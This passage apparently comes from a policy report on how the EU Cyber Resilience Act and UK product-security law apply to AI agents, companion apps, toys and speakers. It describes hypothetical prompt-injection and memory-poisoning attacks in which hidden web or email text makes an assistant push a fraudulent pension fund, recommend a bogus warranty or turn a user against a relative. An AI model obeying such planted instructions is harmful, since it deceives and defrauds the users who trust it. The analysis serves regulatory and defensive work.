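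A publisher that charges for open-source software places it on the market and has a manufacturer's full duties. The same can be true if the publisher makes money from the software in other ways. The European Commission's draft gives the examples of a free VPN app that sells access to extra servers, and a free fitness tracker that people can use only if they let their personal data be used for advertising. By the same reasoning, an open-source agent would be on the market if its publisher sold access to a hosted model through it, or required users to let their conversations be used to train new models.

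Offering optional consultancy does not place free software on the market. Accepting donations usually doesn't either, unless people in practice have to donate to get the software or its updates. The draft also exempts non-profit organisations that put all their earnings after costs towards non-profit aims, even if the software brings in money. If a publisher offers both a paid version and a free one, only the paid version is on the market.

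A company or foundation may still have lighter duties for open-source software that it does not place on the market. The CRA calls the organization an "open-source software steward" if it provides sustained support for software intended for commercial use and ensures that the project remains viable. Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented policy that promotes secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with regulators.

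A steward's reporting duties depend on what it contributes. In the draft, a foundation that only manages a project's branding or organises its events does not have to report attacks. A foundation that hosts the project's infrastructure must report severe incidents, and one that supplies engineers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Stewards cannot use the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and the Act exempts them from fines. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the Commission did not clearly exempt organisations that give only incidental support.

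An individual who publishes an agent for free and makes no money from it has no duties under the Act. Neither do people who contribute code to a project they do not control.

These exemptions make sense for volunteers, but they leave a gap in the coverage of add-ons. Under Recital 20, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as making it available on the market. A registry like ClawHub, where researchers found malicious OpenClaw skills in early 2026, would therefore have no duties as a distributor unless it supplied the skills as part of a business. Someone who uploads a malicious skill is unlikely to comply with product law. If the agent's publisher is only a steward or an unpaid individual, the supply chain may have no manufacturer.

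### Products that need a stricter assessment

For most products, the manufacturer can check its own compliance. Annex III of the CRA lists "important products", for which the checks can be stricter, and divides them into two classes. Class I includes four categories that could contain an agent with social influence:

- general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home
- internet-connected toys that have social interactive features, such as speaking or filming, or that track location
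- wearables for monitoring health, other than medical devices, and wearables intended for children
- browsers

The Act's toy category comes closest to recognising social influence as a reason for caution. Recital 43 mentions harm to users' health, security or safety "through direct manipulation", but its examples are network management, configuration control, virtualisation and the processing of personal data. Lawmakers therefore seem to have meant tampering with systems rather than deceiving people.

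A product belongs to a category only if its "core functionality" matches that category. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an overview on the independent site cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that core functionality means the main features without which the product could not serve its intended purpose. For classification, each product has only one core functionality, and an important component does not make the whole product important. For example, a smartphone does not count as an operating system just because it contains one.

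This test can put agents that do nearly the same thing in different categories. A browser with a built-in agent is an important product because it is a browser. An extension that adds the same agent to someone else's browser is probably an ordinary product. A toy bear that talks using a chatbot is an important product, but the same chatbot in a children's phone app probably isn't. A pendant that listens to an adult all day and offers friendly advice is also an ordinary product, unless its purpose is to monitor health.

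Some assistants are hard to classify. A phone assistant might answer questions, book appointments and turn on the lights at home. The manufacturer identifies the core functionality in its technical documents, but Orrick notes that promotional material and conditions of use also count. A vendor that advertises its assistant as a way to control the smart home will find it difficult to persuade a regulator that controlling the lights is a minor function.

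The manufacturer of a class I product can assess the product itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise, an independent body has to examine the product. Class II products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment even if the manufacturer applies those standards. However, open-source products in either class can follow the ordinary procedure if their manufacturer publishes the technical documentation. Classifying a product as important changes how thoroughly its security is checked, but does not require it to be more honest with its users.

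### Six agents compared

The table applies these rules to six agents, assuming that each is on the EU market after December 2027 and is not a medical device.

| Agent | Does the CRA cover it? | Is a cloud model part of the product? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app on a phone | Yes | Yes, if it is the vendor's own; normally no, if it is another company's | Ordinary |
| The same companion, on a website only | No, unless the site supports a covered product | There is no product for it to belong to | None |
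| Smart speaker with a home assistant | Yes, together with its control app | As for the phone app | Important, class I |
| Internet-connected talking toy | Yes, together with any app it needs | As for the phone app | Important, class I |
| Self-hosted open-source agent | Fully, if its publisher makes money from it; otherwise steward duties or none | Normally no, if users connect it to another company's model | Usually ordinary |
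| Chatbot on a shop's website | No, if it runs as a remote service; yes, if the shop installs it on its own server | As for the phone app, if the chatbot is a product | None, or ordinary if installed |

Whether the shop's chatbot counts as a product depends on how the vendor supplies it, which a customer using the chat window could not tell. If the vendor runs the chatbot and the shop only displays it on a web page, nobody has received any software to operate. If the vendor sells the shop a program to install on its own server, the vendor has supplied a product, because the user of a product can be a business.

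If the companion website's vendor also offers a phone app, parts of the website may fall under the Act. For instance, a web page where users edit the app's memory may support one of the app's functions, which would make it part of the product. The app and the website will also often share a model and a database. The vendor then has to secure these for the app, which also benefits people who use only the website.

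### Does coverage depend on packaging?

One could object that this is an arbitrary way to protect people. A companion's phone app and website may use the same model, hold the same memories of the user and be hijacked by the same attacker. If the companion talks someone out of seeing a doctor, the harm is the same in the app and in a browser. Progressive web apps make the objection stronger, since a vendor can put an icon on the user's phone without supplying a covered product. A vendor could even withdraw its app and keep only the website to avoid the CRA.

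Some good reasons support the distinction. Installed software can often reach a device's files, contacts and microphone, and attackers can use a weak program to get into other systems, which is the danger recital 9 describes. But this difference in risk has little to do with persuasion.

A better argument is that a fix to a web application reaches every user at once, while installed copies can stay vulnerable for years if updates don't reach them, as the cameras in the Mirai botnet showed. It therefore makes sense for product law to concentrate on products the maker has already handed over to users. But this reasoning suits ordinary software flaws better than prompt injection, which has no complete fix. It also doesn't justify treating the two companions differently, because the vendor can update a cloud model as quickly for app users as for web users.

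Another reason is that services have their own security law. Recital 12 refers to the NIS2 Directive, which applies to cloud services, including software as a service, and requires certain organisations to manage the risks to the networks and systems behind their services. DLA Piper (2026) adds the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology in the financial sector. Making every online service comply with the CRA as well would duplicate some of these duties. The Cybersecurity Coalition warns that the cloud parts of covered products could face this duplication because the July guidance did not resolve the potential overlap.

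NIS2 is only a partial substitute for the Cyber Resilience Act. It regulates organisations rather than products, so it doesn't require anyone to assess an agent before people start talking to it. For cloud services, it generally applies only to medium-sized and larger companies. A start-up with 20 employees could run a companion website for hundreds of thousands of people and fall under neither law. It's also debatable whether a companion website is a cloud computing service.

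The case for leaving services to other law is therefore reasonable for a large cloud provider but weak for a small vendor whose agent exists only on the web. For example, the CRA does not apply to the furniture shop's remotely hosted assistant. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend a bogus warranty, NIS2 helps the shop's customers only if it covers the shop or the vendor.

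## What the Cyber Resilience Act demands and whether manipulation counts as a security failure

The CRA covers a companion app on a phone, and it also covers the model if the app's vendor runs it. Since 11 September 2026, the vendor's main duty under the Act has been to report attacks. The duties to build the app securely, keep it secure and show that it complies begin on 11 December 2027. None of these duties mentions persuasion, so whether they help the user of a hijacked companion depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote mainly for ordinary software.

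### The duties, from design to fines

Article 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The aim is to prevent incidents and limit their effects, "including in relation to the health and safety of users". The assessment must cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, so a vendor that markets an AI companion for language practice must also consider the lonely people who will confide in it.

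Orrick reports that, in the Commission's view, the legal threshold for acceptable risk does not depend on a manufacturer's risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the product's intended use. For example, a vendor that cannot stop strangers' web pages from planting memories in its AI companion might have to stop the companion from saving anything it reads online.

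Part I of Annex I requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for the risks, and then lists 13 properties that a product must have where the risk assessment shows they are relevant. These matter most for an AI agent:

- It reaches the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- Its default settings are secure, and the user can reset it to its original state.
- It keeps out people who have no right of access.
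- It protects data, commands, programs and settings from changes the user did not authorise.
- It offers attackers few ways in and limits the damage if they succeed.
- It records relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out.

The duty to limit damage matches David C's advice on prompt injection. A reset would clear a poisoned memory, but it would also erase everything else the companion remembered. The records could show when somebody changed the memory, but the Act does not clearly require a vendor to keep the conversations in which the companion acted on the change.

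Part II covers the manufacturer's duties after the sale. The manufacturer must list the product's software components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates free of charge. It must also have a contact address and a policy for people who report flaws. According to Orrick, the manufacturer must check whether new threats call for new tests, because repeating the same ones is not enough. This matters for prompt injection because attacks are easy to reword.

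These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The vendor must tell buyers the month and year support ends. If an agent is built on another company's model and that company retires the model after two years, the vendor will have to find a replacement and make sure the agent is still secure.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must also complete a conformity assessment. The manufacturer of an ordinary companion app does this itself by writing up the risk assessment and test results, signing a declaration and adding the CE mark. If an important product needs an outside examination, an independent body checks the documents and sample parts. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. A security fix normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, but replacing the model might if the new model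 changes what the companion can do and adds risk.

A regulator can fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Victims do not receive the fines, but a breach may help them prove under product liability law that the product was defective. From December 2027, consumer organisations will also be able to bring collective actions. The article on fines takes effect then too, so a vendor that fails to report an attack today breaches the CRA, but regulators apparently cannot yet fine it under the CRA.

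### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

The CRA defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions.

"Susceptibility" aptly describes a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. The definition does not require a programming mistake or a repairable flaw. Recital 51 also refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", and to outsiders' attempts to alter how an AI system behaves. That recital concerns systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but it would be odd if the same weakness were a vulnerability in a recruitment tool and not in a companion app. As for practical conditions, attackers have already put hidden instructions on thousands of web pages.

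A vendor could reply that the agent is reading text and responding to it, as it was built to do. A telephone doesn't have a vulnerability just because a swindler can call someone on it. The hidden text is also on somebody else's website, outside the product. If every way of misleading a model were a vulnerability, the vendor would be responsible for any lie on the web that misled its agent.

This reply is convincing when an agent receives false information. An assistant that reads 50 fake reviews and recommends a bogus warranty is still working for its user. The reply is much less convincing for prompt injection, because the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's, which a telephone does not do. Regulators will therefore probably treat prompt injection as a vulnerability. The argument for treating memory poisoning as one is stronger, because the attacker changes data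 inside the product.

### Selling a product with a flaw that nobody can fully fix

If prompt injection is a vulnerability, the Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities becomes hard to apply. Every vendor knows about prompt injection, attackers can use it, and nobody can rule it out in an agent built on today's language models. A strict reading would keep all such agents off the EU market from December 2027. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since they wrote special rules for virtual assistants and talking toys.

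On a more workable reading, the vendor deals with the general weakness through the risk assessment and the duty to provide appropriate security. The ban applies only to specific openings in a product that the vendor knows about and can close, such as a link that changes an assistant's memory without asking the user. Microsoft published its findings about such links in February 2026, so a vendor that still allows them in 2028 could hardly claim not to know about them.

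The wording partly supports this reading. The ban applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", and a flaw is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice. A hidden instruction is less useful to an attacker if the agent cannot save it or act on it by spending money or sending messages. Recital 55 also covers requirements that are incompatible with the nature of a product. The manufacturer must then address the risk in another way, for example by limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users.

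Informing users may do little to protect them from persuasion. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels only slightly reduced the chatbot's influence. Limiting the agent's powers doesn't fully protect users either, because a companion that cannot transfer money can still ask its user to do it. The vendor must provide only an "appropriate" level of security against that risk, and regulators have not settled what that means for a conversation.

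The strict reading has one advantage. If the ban covers only the weaknesses a vendor knows about, the vendor has a reason not to look for them. The duty to test regularly is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does will depend largely on how closely regulators examine the tests.

### Does manipulating the user count?

Suppose an attacker plants in a companion app's memory the claim that the user's sister is after her money. Over three weeks, the app turns the user against her sister without crashing, leaking data or spending any money.

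On a narrow view, the CRA protects only systems and data. The properties in Annex I cover such things as access, data, functions and availability, but not what a product tells its user. Recital 50 is the best evidence for this view. It accepts that a security breach can lead to other safety risks, but leaves those risks to other EU laws, with the General Product Safety Regulation as the fallback. The planted memory would still breach the CRA if the vendor had failed to protect the app's data properly, whether or not the companion ever mentioned the sister, but the family quarrel would be a matter for other laws.

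The CRA can also be read more broadly, as protecting people. Article 13 refers to health and safety, and the definition of a "significant cybersecurity risk" includes considerable non-material loss. Recital 10 mentions toys and baby monitors as products for vulnerable consumers. The CRA takes its definition of cybersecurity from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which includes protecting a system's users and other people affected by cyber threats. On this reading, the vendor of an AI companion would have to plan for what a hijacker might persuade someone to do, and provide stronger protection if its users were children or in poor mental health.

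The two views can be reconciled if manipulation is treated as a loss that a security failure can cause, rather than as a security failure itself. Under the CRA, a cybersecurity risk is the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident. The definition of an incident comes from the NIS2 Directive and requires an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Something technical therefore has to go wrong first, and the harm to people then affects how serious the risk is. On this reading, the vendor must take manipulation into account when deciding how much protection the companion needs.

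A hidden instruction that affects only one conversation is a harder case because the attacker has not altered any stored data. But Annex I also protects commands and data that the product is processing, and the attacker has in effect replaced the user's command. A companion that follows a stranger's instructions has also lost its integrity as a service, in the ordinary sense of the word. The vendor's best answer would be that the user chose to share the web page containing the instruction, but she asked only for help with the page.

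Neither view covers a companion that manipulates users on its vendor's orders, because no incident has occurred.

Article 57 gives regulators a power that suits hijacked companions better than anything in Annex I. It covers even products that comply with the Act, if they present a significant cybersecurity risk and also endanger people's health or safety, compliance with laws that protect fundamental rights, or another public interest. The regulator must then require suitable measures, which can include a recall. For instance, if attackers kept finding ways to make a companion encourage self-harm, a regulator could order the vendor to change it or take it off the market, even if it had every required safeguard. This power, like the fines, begins in December 2027.

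### Reporting an attack

Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates (Recital 68). Manufacturers do not have to report flaws that researchers find in good faith.

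The Act doesn't define "malicious actor". The term clearly covers fraudsters, but it is less clear whether it covers the companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations in assistants' memories. They were not testing security in good faith, and users had not agreed to the change, but a vendor could argue that this was just pushy marketing. This uncertainty may affect many reports, because the best-documented attempts at memory poisoning so far came from such companies.

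The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Orrick reports that the Commission wants "aware" to have the same meaning as in existing EU rules on security incidents and data breaches. Under those rules, a company is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has happened. The information can come from any source, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report can trigger the deadlines.

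In a hypothetical case, an Irish vendor with 80 employees sells a companion app and runs its own model. A criminal hides instructions in a web page about pensions. When users share the page with their companion, the companion saves a false memory and starts recommending a fraudulent fund.

| Time | What happens | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A woman complains that her father's companion keeps recommending a fund she cannot trace | Investigate promptly |
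| Monday, 15:00 (hour 0) | Engineers find the same false memory in 40 accounts and trace it to the web page | Start counting, since it now has reliable evidence, and inform the affected users |
| Monday, 18:00 (hour 3) | The vendor stops web pages from changing memories and deletes the false entries | Start the 14 days for the final report |
| Tuesday, 15:00 (hour 24) | The first deadline expires | Have sent an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the app is available |
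| Thursday, 15:00 (hour 72) | The second deadline expires | Have described the app, the flaw, the attack, its own countermeasures and what users can do |
| Monday, two weeks after the fix | The last deadline expires | Have sent a final report on the severity, the impact, the fix and anything it knows about the attacker |

The starting time is open to dispute. If the woman had attached screenshots of the false memory and the web page, a regulator might argue that the clock started at 09:00. If her complaint was vaguer, the vendor has a good case for 15:00, provided it did not leave the message unread.

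According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page on reporting, the vendor files each report once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the national computer security incident response team, here Ireland's, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Irish team then alerts its counterparts in other countries where the app is available, but can delay this on security grounds.

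The final report is due within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available, so a partial defence is enough to start the 14 days when a flaw has no complete fix. Oddly, if the vendor had found no defence at all, the final report would not fall due, although the national team could still ask for updates.

The most useful duty for the 40 users is the vendor's duty to inform them. Article 14 sets no fixed number of hours for this, but the national team can inform users itself if the vendor is too slow. The message must explain the vulnerability and, where necessary, what users can do to limit its effects. It should also tell them that the advice about the fund was false, because someone who reads only that the vendor has fixed a memory problem may still transfer his pension. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, but a warning about the fund is arguably a measure that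 limits the impact.

A vendor that rents its model has a narrower reporting duty. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must report a flaw in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The vendor would not have to report an attack on a rival's companion, even if both companions used the same model. The duty continues after the support period ends, so a vendor must still report attacks on an old companion that it no longer fixes.

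### Is altered persuasion a "severe incident"?

Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it weakens, or could weaken, a product's ability to keep sensitive or important data or functions available, authentic, intact or confidential. It is also severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on the user's systems.

The best argument for treating altered persuasion as a severe incident is that conversation is an AI companion's most important function, and a user who hears a criminal's sales pitch in a trusted voice is not getting the authentic product. Recital 68 supports the opposite reading, because it describes severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes. It would also be a stretch to call the attacker's sentence "malicious code", even though the model acts on it.

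The change in what the companion says is therefore probably not enough. Tampering with its memory is more likely to qualify, since the memory may hold intimate details and Article 14(5) does not repeat the recital's limits. The clearest case is one where an attacker gets into the vendor's server and rewrites the standing instructions for every user.

The classification would make little practical difference in the pension fraud. Both triggers have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and only the final report differs. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. But if the attacker had used an employee's stolen password to rewrite the standing instructions, the product itself might have no flaw. In that case, the vendor would have to report only if the event were a severe incident.

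All of this depends on somebody noticing. The engineers could search for one false sentence in 40 memories. If the hidden instruction had left no trace there, they would have had to find it in private conversations, which a vendor has good reasons not to read.

### Standards that do not yet cover agents

Vendors would normally consult a technical standard to learn what "appropriate" security means. European standards bodies published the first one for the CRA on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for managing security from design to the end of a product's life. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and the later ones will set detailed requirements for particular types of product.

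Regulators must presume a product compliant only when it follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Publishing a standard does not by itself give vendors this protection, and the Commission's announcement does not mention a citation.

The product types the Commission names include door locks, routers, operating systems, browsers and password managers, but not AI agents. The list Nannini and colleagues gave in April 2026 didn't include agents either. At that time ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, was drafting 17 standards for particular products. The vendor of an AI companion can use the general standard published since then to organise a risk assessment, but that standard doesn't provide an agreed test for resistance to prompt injection. A separate standard on cybersecurity under the AI Act was also still a draft in April.

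The vendor of an ordinary companion app can assess its own product even without a standard. The lack of a standard matters more for browsers, which the Act classifies as important products. The working group on the browser standard decided to exclude browsers with agent functions. Orrick reports that a manufacturer can still assess its own product if a standard covers only the core functionality, as long as it deals separately with the risks from other functions. A browser maker might therefore apply the standard to the browser and its own safeguards to the agent. But if the standard excludes such browsers altogether, the maker would probably need an outside assessment, so the riskier product would at least get the stricter check.

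### Can a product stay compliant when AI finds flaws quickly?

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that the CRA has a deeper problem. He thinks it rests on four assumptions:

1. Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale.
3. Attacks are rare and distinct enough to notice.
4. Repairs keep pace with discoveries.

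AI agents that search for flaws weaken the first assumption, but he thinks the Act can cope with that because manufacturers can focus on the most dangerous flaws and document their choices. He argues that the same agents invalidate the other three. A product can pass its assessment and become easy to attack a week later without changing, because an AI agent has found a flaw that was already there.

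His most striking evidence is a set of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with known exploits. The median time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The set includes only exploited flaws, so it measures how quickly attacks come but not how likely a given flaw is to be attacked. He also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. Current models are far stronger, so the 2024 results probably understate his case. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, has issued a formal warning about the same concern, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

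Mayoral-Vilches proposes that conformity should become continuous, with AI agents testing and defending products all the time. He tried this on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, and reports that the defending agent contained attacks that fully compromised the undefended machines. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents of this kind and stands to gain if regulators accept his proposal. This is a reason to want independent tests on more than two robots.

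He also overstates how far the CRA relies on a single assessment. Manufacturers must update the risk assessment, test regularly throughout the support period and correct a product as soon as they have reason to believe it no longer complies. Where a product needs an outside examination, the examining body must follow changes in the state of the art and audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities may also continue to apply after the first release. It applies when a product is "made available", and Orrick reports that this includes each later download of the same software. A flaw that becomes known in March could therefore bring every copy downloaded in April under the ban, although recital 38 refers to when a product is placed on the market.

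His criticism of the reporting duty is harder to answer. If automated attacks are constant, evidence of exploitation may turn up everywhere, or the attacks may leave too little trace to find. A companion that reads the open web could face the same problem if it encounters hidden instructions every day and a few of them work.

The paper sets aside the security of AI products, including prompt injection, so its conclusions do not apply directly to a hijacked AI companion. Its central example is a hidden flaw discovered after the sale. Prompt injection is a weakness known before the sale, but the attacks that work change over time. Continuous testing would help with this, and regulators could ask for much of it without amending the Act, which already requires regular testing.

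Continuous defence is more awkward because an AI agent that guards a companion would have to read what people tell the companion in confidence, whereas one that guards a lawn mower watches commands and network traffic. The guarding agent would also read the attacker's text, so a hidden instruction that hijacks the companion could hijack the guard too.

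## What United Kingdom law covers

A company that sells a talking speaker in Britain has three basic security duties, far fewer than the CRA will impose. It must avoid easily guessed passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long it will supply security updates. A company that sells a companion app with no device almost certainly has none of these duties. Stricter voluntary codes cover both companies, but no regulator enforces them. A user who is harmed must rely mainly on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and the general law of negligence.

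### Which products count

The three duties belong to the PSTI regime, named after the UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2022). Part 1 of the Act defines the products and lets ministers set security requirements for them. The requirements are in the UK government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), regulations that took effect on 29 April 2024.

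The regime applies to a "relevant connectable product" that is new and available to UK consumers. Such a product can be internet-connectable or network-connectable. An internet-connectable product, such as a wi-fi speaker, can send and receive data over the internet. A network-connectable product can't, but it can connect directly to an internet-connectable product. If it connects by Bluetooth or another method outside the internet's own protocols, it must also be able to connect to at least two products at once.

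The two-product condition might exclude the Cayla doll, which reached the internet only through a phone. If the doll could connect to just one phone at a time, its maker would have no duties under the Act today. A modern toy with its own wi-fi connection would be covered.

Ministers have exempted some products that have their own rules, including medical devices, smart meters, vehicle charge points and, since February 2025, most motor vehicles. Some products supplied in Northern Ireland are also exempt, as are desktop computers, laptops, and tablets without a mobile connection, unless the maker designed them exclusively for children under 14. The law covers phones, but an agent such as OpenClaw will often run on an exempt laptop.

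The Act doesn't define "product", so one could argue that an app is a product capable of connecting to the internet. The rest of the text makes this hard to sustain. Section 2 treats software as something people use with a product, and each of the three duties begins with the product's hardware. Software is therefore covered when it belongs to a device, and how much of it is covered depends on the duty:

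| Duty | Software covered, besides the hardware |
|---|---|
| Passwords | Software already on the device, and software that must be installed on it for its intended purposes |
| Contact for reporting flaws | The same, plus other software used for any intended purpose of the device |
| Stated update period | As for the contact duty, if the software can receive security updates; the other software counts only if a manufacturer developed it or had it developed |

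For a smart speaker, the "other software" probably includes the phone app that controls it and the cloud model that answers questions. If the speaker's maker rents the model from another company, the contact duty probably covers the model, but the update duty normally doesn't. The regulations exclude this "other software" for smartphones and tablets with a mobile connection.

### What the three duties require

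The password rule addresses the weakness behind the Mirai botnet. Each device must have its own password, or the user must choose one. A maker can't number its passwords in sequence or base them on public information. But the rule doesn't require a device to have a password. Cayla accepted any phone in range without a code, so it had no password for the rule to cover. The UK government also excluded the PINs that Bluetooth devices use for pairing from the rule.

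Under the contact duty, the maker must tell people where to report a security problem and when to expect an acknowledgement, then progress reports until the problem is resolved. It doesn't have to fix the problem by any deadline. Under the update duty, the maker must publish an end date for security updates and can't later bring it forward, but the period it chooses can be short. The CRA will normally require at least five years of security updates.

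According to the UK government's *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, the regulator is the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach. It can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the deadline for payment. The percentage is higher than the CRA's 2.5%, although the UK's duties are much lighter.

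OPSS can order a recall only if somebody has breached a security requirement. It couldn't order one merely because attackers kept finding ways to speak through a toy. By contrast, from December 2027 an EU regulator could act against a dangerous product even if it complied with the CRA. Fines go to the state. The Act provides compensation for companies that wrongly receive a stop or recall notice, but not for people harmed by insecure products.

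### A speaker, a toy and an app

Suppose a smart speaker has a unique password, a published contact for reporting security problems and a promise of security updates until 2031. Its owner asks the speaker's assistant to summarise an email newsletter. Hidden text in the newsletter instructs the assistant to remember that a certain pension fund is safe. For the next month, the assistant recommends the fund whenever the owner mentions retirement.

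The speaker's maker has met all three duties. The attacker didn't need the password because the owner gave the assistant the newsletter. A researcher who discovers the trick can report it, and the maker must already have stated when it will reply. The update promise helps only if the maker develops a defence. A company could also lawfully sell a wi-fi toy that let strangers plant instructions in its memory.

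The vendor of a companion app that people download to their phones has even fewer duties. The phone is a relevant connectable product, but its maker's duties don't extend to apps that users choose to install. If the maker installs the companion before sale, the duties cover it too, but they still fall on the maker.

Ministers could set further security requirements for connected speakers and toys without a new Act. The UK Parliament gave them power to set requirements that protect the users of connectable products as well as the products themselves. A requirement can refer to software that provides a service through the device, even if the software runs elsewhere and another company supplies it. Ministers could therefore require a speaker's maker to stop web pages and emails from changing the assistant's memory, if both Houses of Parliament approved the regulations. They probably couldn't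 use this power for an app with no device.

### What the voluntary codes ask

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems with or without a device, so it includes the companion app. The Code, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles for the developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. The introduction names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The numbered provisions don't mention it, but several of them apply to it:

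- Provision 2.2 asks developers and deployers to make the system withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.
- Provision 2.6 limits the system's permissions on other systems to those it needs.
- Provision 5.4.1 asks for checks on data and inputs when developers design the model.
- Provision 3.2 asks developers to tell deployers about threats they can't resolve, and deployers to tell users.

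Provision 3.2 is the most relevant to prompt injection because nobody has a complete fix for it. Under this provision, the vendor of a furniture shop's assistant would have to warn the shop that a hidden instruction could change the assistant's recommendations, and the shop would have to warn its customers. The Code also recommends logging changes to standing instructions, being able to restore the system to a known good state, and helping users after an incident. That help could include telling users which advice the attacker had influenced, although this isn't explicit in the Code.

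The Code gives businesses more freedom than the CRA. Deployers may consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose protections.

The government also commissioned a guide to putting the Code into practice, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. One of its examples is a small retailer's shopping chatbot. Sotiropoulos recommends working out how an attacker might approach the chatbot, and validating inputs to prevent prompt injection, although a reworded attack may get past such checks. Misuse of AI systems, such as producing misinformation, is outside the guide's scope, though he notes that security controls can reduce it. He also tells chatbot developers to consider the legal and reputational risks of misleading content, so the guide covers bad advice mainly as a risk to the business that runs the chatbot.

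The government intended the Code to become an international standard, and it largely has. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the same 13 principles and much of the same wording. Like the Code, it mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in a numbered provision. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. A separate ETSI document explains how to assess a system against the standard, which makes it easier for a shop to require compliance in its contract with a vendor. Meeting the standard creates no presumption of compliance with the CRA unless the EU cites it.

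A third document, the Software Security Code of Practice of May 2025, is for companies that sell software to other organisations. It covers secure development, protection of the systems that build the software, maintenance, and communication with customers. The AI Code is, by its own description, an addendum to the software code, so the vendor of the shop's assistant should follow both. The software code covers general security, and the AI Code adds the provisions relevant to prompt injection.

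A vendor that ignores all three documents faces no fine under them. It may lose customers who insist on compliance, and it could break consumer law if it falsely claims to follow a code. The documents could also count against it in a negligence case.

### Bills and powers that might reach an agent

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the UK's rules for organisations that run important networks and services. It would regulate more services, require more incident reporting and give regulators stronger powers, according to Comms Council UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading* (2026). The industry body expected the Bill to become law in mid-2026, but the Commons was still considering amendments from the Lords on 24 November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the Bill as still progressing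 through Parliament four days later.

According to UK Parliament's official description, the Bill covers only systems that people use or rely on for "essential activities". The Bill could apply to a hijacked agent that ran inside a hospital's systems or disrupted a large cloud service, but it would be much less likely to apply to a companion app that gave its users bad advice. Business Quarter reports that technology providers might have to tell customers about significant incidents. If the furniture shop's vendor were a regulated provider, the shop might learn of an attack this way. The people who had used the chat window might hear nothing, because the vendor's customer is the shop.

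Ministers have also proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment, dated 19 October 2026, would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry. The amendment could eventually produce better evidence about hijacked agents, but it wouldn't by itself protect their users.

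The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 is a more natural place for rules on talking toys. It lets ministers regulate products that endanger people's health or safety. Because it defines a product as a tangible item, ministers could regulate a toy and probably the software that makes it work, but not a companion app alone. The Act mostly confers powers, so a toy maker would have new duties only once ministers made regulations under it.

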